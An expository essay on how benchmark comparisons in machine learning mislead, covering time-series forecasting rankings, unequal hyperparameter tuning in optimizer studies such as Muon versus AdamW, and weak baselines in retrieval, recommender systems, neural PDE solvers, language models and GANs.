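In long-term time-series forecasting, papers have repeatedly reported new best models. The TimeMixer paper reported that its model had the lowest error in 94% of comparisons in one experiment, and the TimeXer paper, published the same year, reported 86% for its own model. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, tuned five leading models on 14 datasets, training more than 3,500 networks, and found that none was consistently best. The table gives the models' mean squared errors, where lower is better, and their mean ranks by that error.

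| Model | Mean error, all 14 datasets | Mean error without MotorImagery | Mean rank, all 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2.93 |
| TimeXer | 0.71 | 0.49 | 2.93 |
| PatchTST | 0.74 | 0.50 | 2.93 |
| DLinear | 0.80 | 0.51 | 3.21 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 2,593 | 3.00 |

Nearly all of iTransformer's large apparent lead in mean error comes from MotorImagery, a dataset of brain signals, where its error was 1.7 and the other models' errors were between 3.6 and 4.6. TimeMixer's mean error is enormous because its training sometimes failed on a dataset of exchange rates. Mean ranks hide iTransformer's advantage on MotorImagery, which matters to someone who needs to forecast brain signals, and TimeMixer's training failures, which matter to anyone who needs a reliable model.

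Other reasonable choices also changed the winner. On six of the datasets, Brigato and colleagues left out one of the four standard forecast lengths at a time and got three different leaders, in one case by a margin of 0.001. The iTransformer paper had averaged its results over four similar datasets, which raised the model's share of wins from 33% to 71%. Counting four similar datasets as one observation is sensible, but a win rate that can double as a result is weak evidence that the model is better in general.

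Brigato and colleagues also built a model of their own, iPatch, by combining ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. It had the best mean rank of the six models, but a test for any difference among them gave $p = 0.95$. They did claim that iPatch was significantly better than iTransformer, which it beat on 11 of the 14 datasets, and reported a p-value of 0.05. The exact two-sided value is slightly above the threshold:

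$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{14}{11} + \binom{14}{12} + \binom{14}{13} + \binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}} = \frac{940}{16{,}384} \approx 0.057.$$

Six models make 15 pairs, so we would expect about one result this lopsided even if all six were equally good. iPatch was meant to improve on iTransformer, so comparing the two was natural, but the evidence is still weak. These tests also don't prove that the models are equally good, because 14 datasets are too few to detect small differences reliably.

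Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, an expanded study covering eight models and about 5,000 networks. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) goes further, arguing that researchers risk making lower error on a fixed set of datasets and forecast lengths their goal, instead of better forecasts.

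### Choosing datasets on purpose

Researchers don't choose datasets at random, as the sign test assumes, and a deliberate choice can be more informative. Suppose Cedar's inventors think it beats Birch because it handles long documents better. Two datasets of long documents and two of short ones would test that explanation more directly than twenty random datasets of mixed length. Deliberate selection also lets researchers discard bad data, as Erickson and colleagues did. Brigato and colleagues recommend looking for datasets on which models perform differently, because they saw substantial differences on only two of their 14.

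But selecting datasets by their results is risky. TabZilla's 36 datasets were chosen for separating the methods, using results that Tschalzev and colleagues later found to be distorted by poor tuning. They therefore question whether the benchmark as a whole is valid. Even with good tuning, a collection chosen for large differences between methods will exaggerate how much the choice of method matters on ordinary data. The danger is greater when the person choosing has a method to promote. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of every time series. It beat the baseline on all 20 hand-picked datasets.

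A better approach is to choose datasets for their content, before seeing how the methods rank on them. *Metritocracy* (2025) applies a related idea to metrics, looking for small subsets that still represent the full set. If a model ranks near the top on enough of the original metrics, the subset has to reflect that. Researchers could choose datasets that span a range of sizes and subjects and publish the reasons for each choice, as TabArena does.

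A p-value from the sign test has no clear meaning when the datasets are not a random sample. Researchers can still report results separately for each kind of data. Someone with a table of 5,000 rows will learn more from TabPFNv2's lead on small datasets than from any model's average over all 51 datasets.

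## Unequal tuning and narrow hyperparameter searches

Cedar's inventors tried forty hyperparameter settings for their own method and only one for Birch. Adding more datasets would not make the comparison fair, because Cedar would have the same advantage on every new dataset if they kept tuning this way.

The *search space* is the range of hyperparameter values that an experimenter tries, such as learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1. The *tuning budget* is the number of settings tried, or the amount of computation used to try them. Budgets that are equal by one measure can be unequal by the other. If a Cedar run takes twice as long as a Birch run, trying forty settings of Cedar takes as much computing time as trying eighty of Birch.

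Leaving a hyperparameter at its default amounts to searching over a single value. Much of the evidence on how this affects rankings comes from comparisons of *optimizers*, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as an update rule together with the hyperparameters that the experimenter is free to change. By this definition, the popular optimizer Adam with every hyperparameter tuned is a different optimizer from Adam with one hyperparameter fixed.

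Tuning a neglected hyperparameter can make a large difference. Adam's formula contains a constant, $\epsilon$, originally meant to prevent division by zero, and researchers usually leave it at $10^{-8}$. When Choi and colleagues tuned $\epsilon$ for Adam and two related optimizers on four tasks, the best values spanned ten orders of magnitude. NAdam, one of the related optimizers, reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet with $\epsilon = 9{,}475$, while the best published result with standard image preprocessing had been 76.5%.

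### Why identical search spaces can be unfair

Hyperparameters with the same name often need different values in different methods, so giving every method the same search space can exclude the best value for some of them. One example is *weight decay*, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that it worked best at about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and at about 0.1 for AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers of language models use. A search from 0 to 0.2 would include AdamW's best value but miss Lion's. For less closely related optimizers, hyperparameters with the same name can even have different units, so there is no meaningful way to make their ranges equal.

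Identical settings are a special case of identical search spaces. For what it calls a fair comparison, *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) replaces AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, in published recipes for training image models and keeps everything else the same. The learning rates in those recipes had been tuned for AdamW, and Muon's own settings came from work on language models, so the paper rightly treats its results as a lower bound on what Muon can do. Because the settings favoured AdamW, a win for Muon is more convincing, while a loss would be weak evidence against it.

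Choi and colleagues instead gave each optimizer its own search space. They chose the ranges after initial experiments and checked that the best values were not at the edge of a range, which would have suggested that better ones lay outside it. This is fairer, but the tuning budget is hard to state because, as they acknowledge, their first guesses drew on years of experience with particular models and optimizers, which can't be converted into a number of trials.

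### When one optimizer can imitate another

For some pairs of optimizers, theory predicts the ranking. Let $\theta_t$ be the model's numbers at step $t$, and $g_t$ the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) takes a step in the opposite direction, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t.$$

*Momentum* also remembers earlier gradients, with a weight $\gamma$ that determines how quickly they fade:

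$$u_{t+1} = \gamma u_t + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, u_{t+1}.$$

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides one by the root of the other, so that each number in the model gets its own step size. Without a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, its rule is

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \frac{m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}} + \epsilon}.$$

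Momentum with $\gamma = 0$ is exactly SGD. Adam can imitate momentum if $\epsilon$ is large enough. Set $\beta_1 = \gamma$ and $\alpha = \epsilon\eta/(1-\gamma)$. Then $m_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)u_{t+1}$, and Adam's step becomes

$$\eta\, u_{t+1} \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}} + \epsilon}.$$

As $\epsilon$ grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the step approaches momentum's.

Choi and colleagues turn this into a general definition. An update rule $M$ is a special case of $N$, written $M \subseteq N$, if for every hyperparameter setting $\phi$ of $M$ there is a sequence of settings $\psi^1, \psi^2, \dots$ of $N$ such that

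$$\lim_{i \to \infty} N(H_t, \psi^i_t) = M(H_t, \phi_t)$$

at every step $t$ and for every history $H_t$ of earlier positions, errors and gradients. The examples above give the chain

$$\text{SGD} \subseteq \text{momentum} \subseteq \text{Adam}.$$

If $M \subseteq N$, the search for $N$ includes settings that behave almost exactly like the best setting of $M$, so a fully tuned $N$ can't do worse than a fully tuned $M$. This holds for any measure of performance, as long as the researcher tunes for that measure.

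Published results seemed to contradict this. Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, reported that Adam generalized worse than SGD on every deep learning task they tried. But they tuned only the learning rate and how it fell during training. With $\epsilon$ at its default, Adam can't imitate momentum, so there was no longer reason to expect it to do at least as well as SGD.

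Using Wilson and colleagues' code for an image classifier, Choi and colleagues repeated the original search and again found higher test error for Adam. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimizers in the comparison reached nearly the same test error. They also re-evaluated a comparison by Schneider and colleagues (2019), who had tuned only learning rates and found that Adam did worse than momentum on one image task and worse than SGD on a language model of *War and Peace*. When Choi and colleagues tuned all the optimizer settings, Adam beat momentum and momentum beat SGD on both tasks.

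These experiments covered a representative subset of the earlier results, so they don't show that every reported disadvantage of Adam came from poor tuning. The inclusion argument also doesn't apply to optimizers that can't approximate each other. Choi and colleagues found no clear winner among the three most general optimizers they tested.

### Tuning with a limited budget

A more general method usually has more hyperparameters to tune. Trying every combination of three values for each of four hyperparameters takes $3^4 = 81$ runs, while trying three learning rates takes three. A researcher who can do only ten runs might get better results from the simpler method, even if the general one would perform better with each at its best setting.

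Choi and colleagues gave each optimizer a budget of 10, 50 or 100 settings, depending on the task, and noticed afterwards that fewer than 20 would often have been enough. But these counts leave out the initial experiments they used to choose the search spaces. Sivaprasad, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, included tuning effort in the comparison. They found Adam the most practical choice, especially with small budgets, when tuning only its learning rate worked well. Both studies favour Adam, which benefits from its flexibility when the budget is large and from its good defaults when the budget is small.

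Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) compared fifteen optimizers in *Descending through a Crowded Valley* and found that none was best across all tasks. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one. A paper that compares its tuned new optimizer with one untuned baseline may therefore report a gain that readers could get by trying a few existing optimizers.

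Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how a method's score depends on the budget. Suppose a researcher tries $n$ settings drawn independently at random from the search space, and let $V$ be the validation score of one random setting. The best of the $n$ scores is at most $v$ only if all of them are, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. The probability that the best score is exactly $v$ is therefore $P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n$, and the expected best score is

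$$\mathbb{E}[V^*_n] = \sum_v v \left[ P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n \right].$$

Take two invented methods. Method A scores 80 with every setting. Method B scores 90 with a tenth of its settings and 70 with the rest. After $n$ trials, B's best score is still 70 with probability $0.9^n$, so its expected best score is

$$70 \times 0.9^n + 90 \times (1 - 0.9^n) = 90 - 20 \times 0.9^n.$$

| Trials per method | A: expected best | B: expected best | Chance that B's best beats A's |
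|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 72.0 | 10% |
| 6 | 80 | 79.4 | 47% |
| 7 | 80 | 80.4 | 52% |
| 20 | 80 | 87.6 | 88% |

B overtakes A at the seventh trial. Two teams that run five and twenty trials would probably publish opposite rankings, even if both ran their experiments correctly. A team that runs one seven-trial search still has a 48% chance of finding A ahead. Dodge and colleagues found a real crossover of this kind in classifying the sentiment of film reviews, where logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to ten hyperparameter settings and a neural network had the higher expected score with more than ten.

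The curve depends on the search space as well as the method. If B's inventors searched a range in which only one setting in twenty was good, B would not overtake A until the fourteenth trial. Researchers who publish such a curve therefore have to publish the search space too. The formula assumes random search, so it doesn't describe a search that uses early results to choose later settings.

In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation for Muon and AdamW. They tried 23 settings of each optimizer on two small language models and two image tasks, then calculated how well a researcher who could try only a few of those settings would do on average. The table shows how much higher the researcher's expected loss would be than that of the best of the 23 settings, using the average validation loss during training.

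| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

With full tuning and equal data, Muon's average loss was 3.3% and 4.5% lower than AdamW's on the language models. A researcher who tried one random setting of each could easily have found AdamW ahead, but trying five settings would usually have revealed Muon's advantage. These figures are specific to the 23 settings, and a better choice of candidates for Muon could have narrowed the difference.

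### Muon against AdamW

The largest recent dispute about tuning concerns Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. AdamW rescales the update to each parameter separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It computes a momentum matrix for the layer, with singular value decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, and replaces it with approximately $UV^\top$. The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the update in each direction, so removing it makes the directions roughly equal in strength and stops a few dominant ones from determining most of the step. SOAP and Shampoo also use the matrix structure.

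The inclusion argument doesn't apply to AdamW and Muon, because no choice of settings turns either into the other. Researchers have to run experiments, and they usually report a *speedup*, the amount of training data AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. Papers on new optimizers have commonly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2.

Wen and colleagues (2025) suspected that the baselines were poorly tuned. Several of these papers had trained AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Another optimizer could therefore be twice as fast as the old baseline but no better than a tuned AdamW.

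"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The search changed one hyperparameter at a time for each optimizer, keeping a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change helped. Six combinations of model size and training length got the full search, and in six more, only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted were retuned. No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast. The largest Muon model averaged 67.0 on ten language tasks, while the AdamW model averaged 67.2.

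A full search at 1.2 billion parameters for every optimizer would have taken too much compute, so Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to the twelve smaller cases and used it to predict good settings. They checked the prediction for AdamW with a full search, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They did not run this check for Muon. They had also concluded that Muon needed only a new learning rate as models grew, while for AdamW they also adjusted weight decay, batch size and learning-rate warm-up.

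In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (December 2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues offered a different explanation for the shrinking speedup. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model and derived rules for changing its settings on larger models. As layers get wider, the learning-rate rule keeps the effect of each update about the same size. The weight-decay rule makes the fraction of each weight removed per step at the peak learning rate inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size up to 1.4 billion parameters.

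When Qiu and colleagues left the settings unchanged as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, close to what Wen and colleagues had found. Doubling or halving the learning rate and weight decay on the larger models did not improve any of the four optimizers.

Small tuning errors matter so much because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. If loss is proportional to $C^{-a}$, where $C$ is computation, then a small relative change in loss corresponds to a relative change in computation $1/a$ times as large. Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of $a$ as low as 0.05, which makes the factor 20. A setting that raises the loss by 0.5% then looks like a 10% drop in efficiency, enough to create or hide a 1.1× speedup.

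This makes poor scaling of Muon's settings a plausible cause of the disagreement, but doesn't prove it. The two teams also used different training data, and Qiu and colleagues trained on about 0.12 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per step, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. A decisive test would apply the December rules to the earlier study's 1.2-billion-parameter models.

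### The dispute in 2026

Some members of the first team returned to the problem in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary Muon again gained only about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. But when they replaced weight decay with a rule that fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update, Muon's speedup over AdamW was 1.2 to 1.3 times and grew with longer training. This supports the suspicion that weight decay is part of the problem. The comparison doesn't isolate Muon's contribution, however, because the baseline was ordinary AdamW and the same rule also improved Adam.

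In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) questioned fitting a separate curve to each optimizer's results and extrapolating. When they refitted AdamW's curve repeatedly, leaving out one training run each time, one coefficient averaged 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612. Wen and colleagues' prediction that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters deserves little weight because it relied on separate curves. Volkova and colleagues instead fitted curves with shared exponents and a single data-efficiency factor for each optimizer. Muon's factor was 2.08 on one family of models and 1.41 on another, trained on different data. Their formula assumes that the factor is the same at every model size, so these numbers can't show whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow.

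Optimizer rankings can depend on training length as well as model size. Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, varied training length by a factor of up to 256 and searched for a new learning rate each time. (Qiu also co-wrote the December 2025 reply.) Muon's advantage over AdamW stayed roughly constant. Another optimizer, ADANA, started well behind Muon but overtook it in the longest runs, so a benchmark with one training length could have ranked either one higher.

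| Study | Model sizes (parameters) | Source of Muon's settings on the larger models | Muon's speedup over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | Learning rate predicted from smaller models | At most 1.4, falling to about 1.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | Scaling rules for learning rate and weight decay | About 1.4 at every size |
| Volkova and colleagues | 50 million to 1.5 billion | New learning rate at each size, other settings from the smallest model | 2.08 or 1.41, depending on the model family |
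| Everett and Qiu | 51 to 253 million | New learning rate at each size and training length | Roughly constant as training lengthens |

The largest experiments come from the chip company NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on as many as 3 trillion tokens, and Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW. They could not search for the best settings at this scale either. They chose learning rates that made the average update equally large for each optimizer, used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout and did not tune $\epsilon$. Qiu and colleagues had argued that matching update sizes is the wrong way to scale Muon's learning rate. If they are right, the NVIDIA comparison may understate Muon's advantage. It could also overstate that advantage, because AdamW's weight decay was not tuned separately. The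 comparison is good evidence that Muon works in very large training runs, but weaker evidence of how much it improves on AdamW with the best settings.

Most of these speedups measure only data or the network's computation, not the time the optimizer takes for its own calculations. In the experiments of Akhtar and colleagues, a standard version of Muon took up 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW. Muon still won on images when both had equal time, but AdamW won on language. Their language models had at most 34 million parameters, however, and Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation can keep the extra time per step under 10% on larger models. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) concludes that no optimizer replaces AdamW in every context, because the ranking depends on scale, batch size, tuning budget and whether the aim is to save data, time or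 memory.

By late 2026, the evidence suggested that Muon did reduce the amount of data needed for training, though usually by much less than the claimed factor of two. The argument that this saving must disappear as models grow had become weak, because the studies that found it shrinking had not tuned Muon's weight decay separately for the largest models. But nobody had tuned both optimizers thoroughly at the scale of the NVIDIA experiments.

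### Re-evaluations with tuning gaps of their own

Researchers who re-evaluate a new method naturally worry most about a weak baseline, but if they tune the baseline more carefully than its rivals, they can introduce the opposite bias. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found an example of this in their own benchmark of optimizers. As Everett and Qiu describe it, SOAP overtook another optimizer, AdEMAMix, in long training runs when AdEMAMix kept a setting from shorter runs. Retuning that setting put AdEMAMix ahead again.

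*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposed weakening Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls during training. To isolate the effect, it compared this version with ordinary Muon and changed only the decay rule. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested the idea on very small language models. With the same settings for both versions, the new rule reduced computation by a factor of 1.52. When Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each version, the factor was only 1.03.

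The shared decay setting favoured the new rule because it was too high for both versions and the new rule decays less. Under Xin's learning-rate schedule, the new rule applies only about 73% as much decay over the whole run as the old one with the same coefficient. Ordinary Muon recovered about 90% of the difference once it had a lower setting of its own. The shared setting came from a formula that Microsoft developed for its own models, so the experiment shows that unequal tuning can produce a gain of this size, but not how much of the original paper's gain came from it.

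The remaining advantage appears to be real, because the new rule did better in all four pairs of seeds. It also grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error) between the smallest and largest models. That trend is uncertain, since Xin used only one seed for the larger models and some of the best settings seemed to lie outside the range tested.

Xin also estimated the effect of predicting the largest model's settings from those of the two smaller ones. The predicted settings were too high for both versions and raised the error by 0.0014 for ordinary Muon and 0.0020 for the new rule. These increases mostly cancel, so using predicted settings for both would have given the new rule an advantage of 0.0045, close to 0.0051. Retuning only one version would have distorted the comparison more, giving an advantage of 0.0031 if only ordinary Muon was retuned and 0.0065 if only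 the new rule was.

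## Weak baselines and the fields whose rankings they distorted

By trying forty settings for Cedar and only one for Birch, Cedar's inventors turned Birch into a *weak baseline*. A baseline is weak if its score in the table is well below what existing methods could achieve under the same conditions. Poor tuning is only one possible cause:

| Form of weak baseline | How Cedar's inventors could produce it |
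|---|---|
| Untuned | They run Birch with default settings, or with settings chosen for other data |
| Outdated | They leave out Dogwood, a published method that already beats Birch |
| Given less | They start Cedar from a larger pretrained network, or train it on more articles |
| Badly implemented | They write their own version of Birch, and it contains a mistake |
| Copied | They take Birch's score from a paper that prepared or split the data differently |

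Cedar may still be the better method in all these cases. To find out, somebody has to strengthen the baseline and repeat the comparison.

### Gains that don't add up

Suppose a well-tuned Birch would reach 93.0% accuracy on News, but the only published score for it is 91.8%. Four teams each propose a new method, copy the 91.8% into their tables, and report gains of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 points. Every number in the four papers can be correct, yet the best method reaches 92.7%, which is less than Birch could already have reached with better tuning. A reader who added up the gains would wrongly conclude that accuracy had risen to 94.6%.

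Armstrong and colleagues (2009) found this pattern in ad-hoc retrieval, the task of finding documents in a fixed collection that match a new query. They concluded that the improvements reported in many papers "don't add up", as Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) recount in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*. Lin later examined two neural retrieval methods from leading conferences and found that neither was significantly better than carefully tuned existing methods.

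Weak baselines can persist because one paper's new method becomes the next paper's baseline. If researchers compare neural methods only with other neural methods, each new one can improve on the last and still perform worse than an older method of another kind. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found an example among systems that recommend research articles. A neural method called CDL placed 5.4% of the articles a user wanted among its first 50 recommendations, and a later one, CVAE, placed 7.7%. In the same comparison as CVAE, a simple method that looks for articles with similar content and similar readers placed 18.4%.

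### How common weak baselines are

The most careful count comes from computational physics. Partial differential equations can describe how the speed and pressure of a fluid change over space and time. Standard solvers approximate the solution on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate solutions faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 82 papers that compared the speed of the two approaches on equations related to fluids. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed to beat a standard solver.

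McGreivy and Hakim checked the main claim of each of these 76 papers against two rules:

- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
- Use a standard solver that is efficient for the equation in question.

Researchers often break the first rule by timing their network against the very accurate solver that produced its training data. The network is less accurate than that solver, which would itself run many times faster on a coarser grid. The measured speedup therefore doesn't show that the network is faster at equal accuracy.

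The comparison broke at least one rule in 60 of the 76 papers (79%), was doubtful in two, and was fair in 14. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure, they usually gave the paper the benefit of the doubt. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. These are four of the results:

| Paper | Published speed of the neural solver | Speed against a stronger baseline |
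|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Kochkov and colleagues | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Lu and colleagues | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Tang and colleagues | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In the first case, the original baseline used a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The stronger baseline needed only 7 by 7 because it used a more elaborate approximation inside each cell. The standard solver won seven of the ten comparisons, and the neural method kept a smaller advantage in the other three.

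McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so their figure of seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. Their count of 60 also depends on their own judgement of which solvers are efficient. But both are specialists in the area, and they published a reason for each verdict.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) reports a much larger but cruder count for *graph learning*, which is machine learning on networks such as molecules (atoms joined by bonds) or articles linked by citations. Ritzert used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in an earlier paper.

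That percentage exaggerates the problem because a paper counts if it has even one low score. The papers contain about 31 results on average. If each result independently had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse through luck alone, about 54% of papers would contain at least one such result. The true rate of false alarms is unknown. Many results have no earlier score to compare with, which lowers the rate. However, Ritzert raised it by comparing each score with the best one on record without correcting for the number of tests. When neither of the two papers being compared gave a standard deviation, any difference counted as significant. The automated process may also have matched some results from incompatible experiments.

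In 38.5% of cases, using a method's best score on record would have closed at least half of its gap to the state of the art. Low scores were less common on datasets from the Open Graph Benchmark, whose public leaderboard lists the best results. This suggests that some researchers use low scores because they don't know of better ones.

### Newer methods that fell behind older ones

Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. The standard design, the LSTM, dates from 1997. The recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search, were newer and had better published scores.

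Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that the difference came from tuning. They gave each design the same number of parameters and tuned all three with the same automatic search, which needed thousands of evaluations. They scored the models by *perplexity*. If a model assigns probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ words, its perplexity is

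$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 60 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among 60 words. The table shows results for models with 24 to 28 million parameters.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
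| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

All three designs improved on the Penn Treebank, but the LSTM improved most and moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, as is hard to avoid when developing a method. They admit that their setup may somehow favour LSTMs. In a parallel study, however, Merity and colleagues reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank with an LSTM of the same size.

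The reversal was less complete than it looks. Melis and colleagues estimated that a difference of 1.0 is reliable in these experiments. The LSTM led NAS by 1.4 on the Penn Treebank, but they had tried LSTMs with up to four layers and NAS with only one. A one-layer LSTM led by only 0.2. On a third dataset, where the models predicted characters instead of words, the LSTM and the RHN tied, and neither matched the best published RHN. That model had trained for about ten times as long, so this time Melis and colleagues were probably the ones who trained a method too little. The new ranking did not matter for long, because transformers soon replaced all three designs.

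In recommendation, some of the methods that came out ahead were much simpler than their rivals. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues collected 18 papers from four conference series between 2015 and 2018, each proposing a neural method for choosing a short list of items for a user. They could reproduce the results of only seven. To each of these seven comparisons they added several simple methods, including one that recommends items similar to those a user already likes. It measures the similarity of items $a$ and $b$ by

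$$\frac{\sum_u x_{ua}\, x_{ub}}{\sqrt{\sum_u x_{ua}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_u x_{ub}^2} + h},$$

where $x_{ua}$ is user $u$'s rating of item $a$ and the sums run over all users. The constant $h$ lowers the similarity of items with few ratings, which may look alike by coincidence. The inventors of one neural method had included this baseline but left out $h$. The inventors of another had varied only how many similar items it consults. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings for each simple method.

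Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones, but the margins varied widely. On data from the review site Epinions, a neural method called CMN put the right item in its top five 42% of the time, while recommending the same popular items to everybody achieved 54%. On Pinterest data, the neural method NeuMF scored 70.2% and the best simple method 71.1%. Such a small lead is weak evidence that the simple method is better, especially when it is the best of several baselines. On film ratings, NeuMF clearly beat the simple methods, 54.9% to 49.2%, but a linear method from 2011 called SLIM reached 55.9%.

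Another neural method, SpectralCF, owed its success to an odd data split. On the split its inventors published for one set of film ratings, its recall was 50% higher than the best simple method's. Popular films made up far more of that test set than they would in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made random splits by the procedure in the paper, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular films to everyone. They asked the inventors about the split but received no explanation.

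The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat all the simple methods by 10% to 20%. On Netflix ratings, it found more of the relevant films than SLIM did in a list of 50 (41.4% against 40.0%), but the two were nearly equal on a metric that also rewards putting relevant films near the top.

A longer study by the group, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), raised the number of reproducible methods to 12. Simple methods could outperform 11 of them, and none was consistently better than existing non-neural methods that learn from data, such as SLIM.

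### Advantages that mostly disappeared

In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. After the first GANs appeared in 2014, researchers proposed many variants with different training objectives. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven of them on four datasets in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, using essentially the same network design for all. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each variant on each dataset, then retrained the variant 50 times with its best setting and new seeds.

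Their main metric, the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), uses an existing image classifier to turn each image into a list of numbers. It then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these numbers for real images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

Lower is better. These are the averages for four of the variants on three of the datasets:

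| Variant | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN (2014) | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently outperformed the non-saturating GAN from 2014. However, WGAN had a better (lower) average score on all three of these datasets, although the difference on digits is negligible. On clothing, its lead of 5.0 is about 16 times the standard error from the 50 reruns. But those reruns all use settings from a single search, so they can't show whether another search would have found better settings for the older GAN. WGAN was also more sensitive to reusing search ranges chosen on a different dataset, while the non-saturating GAN still performed well.

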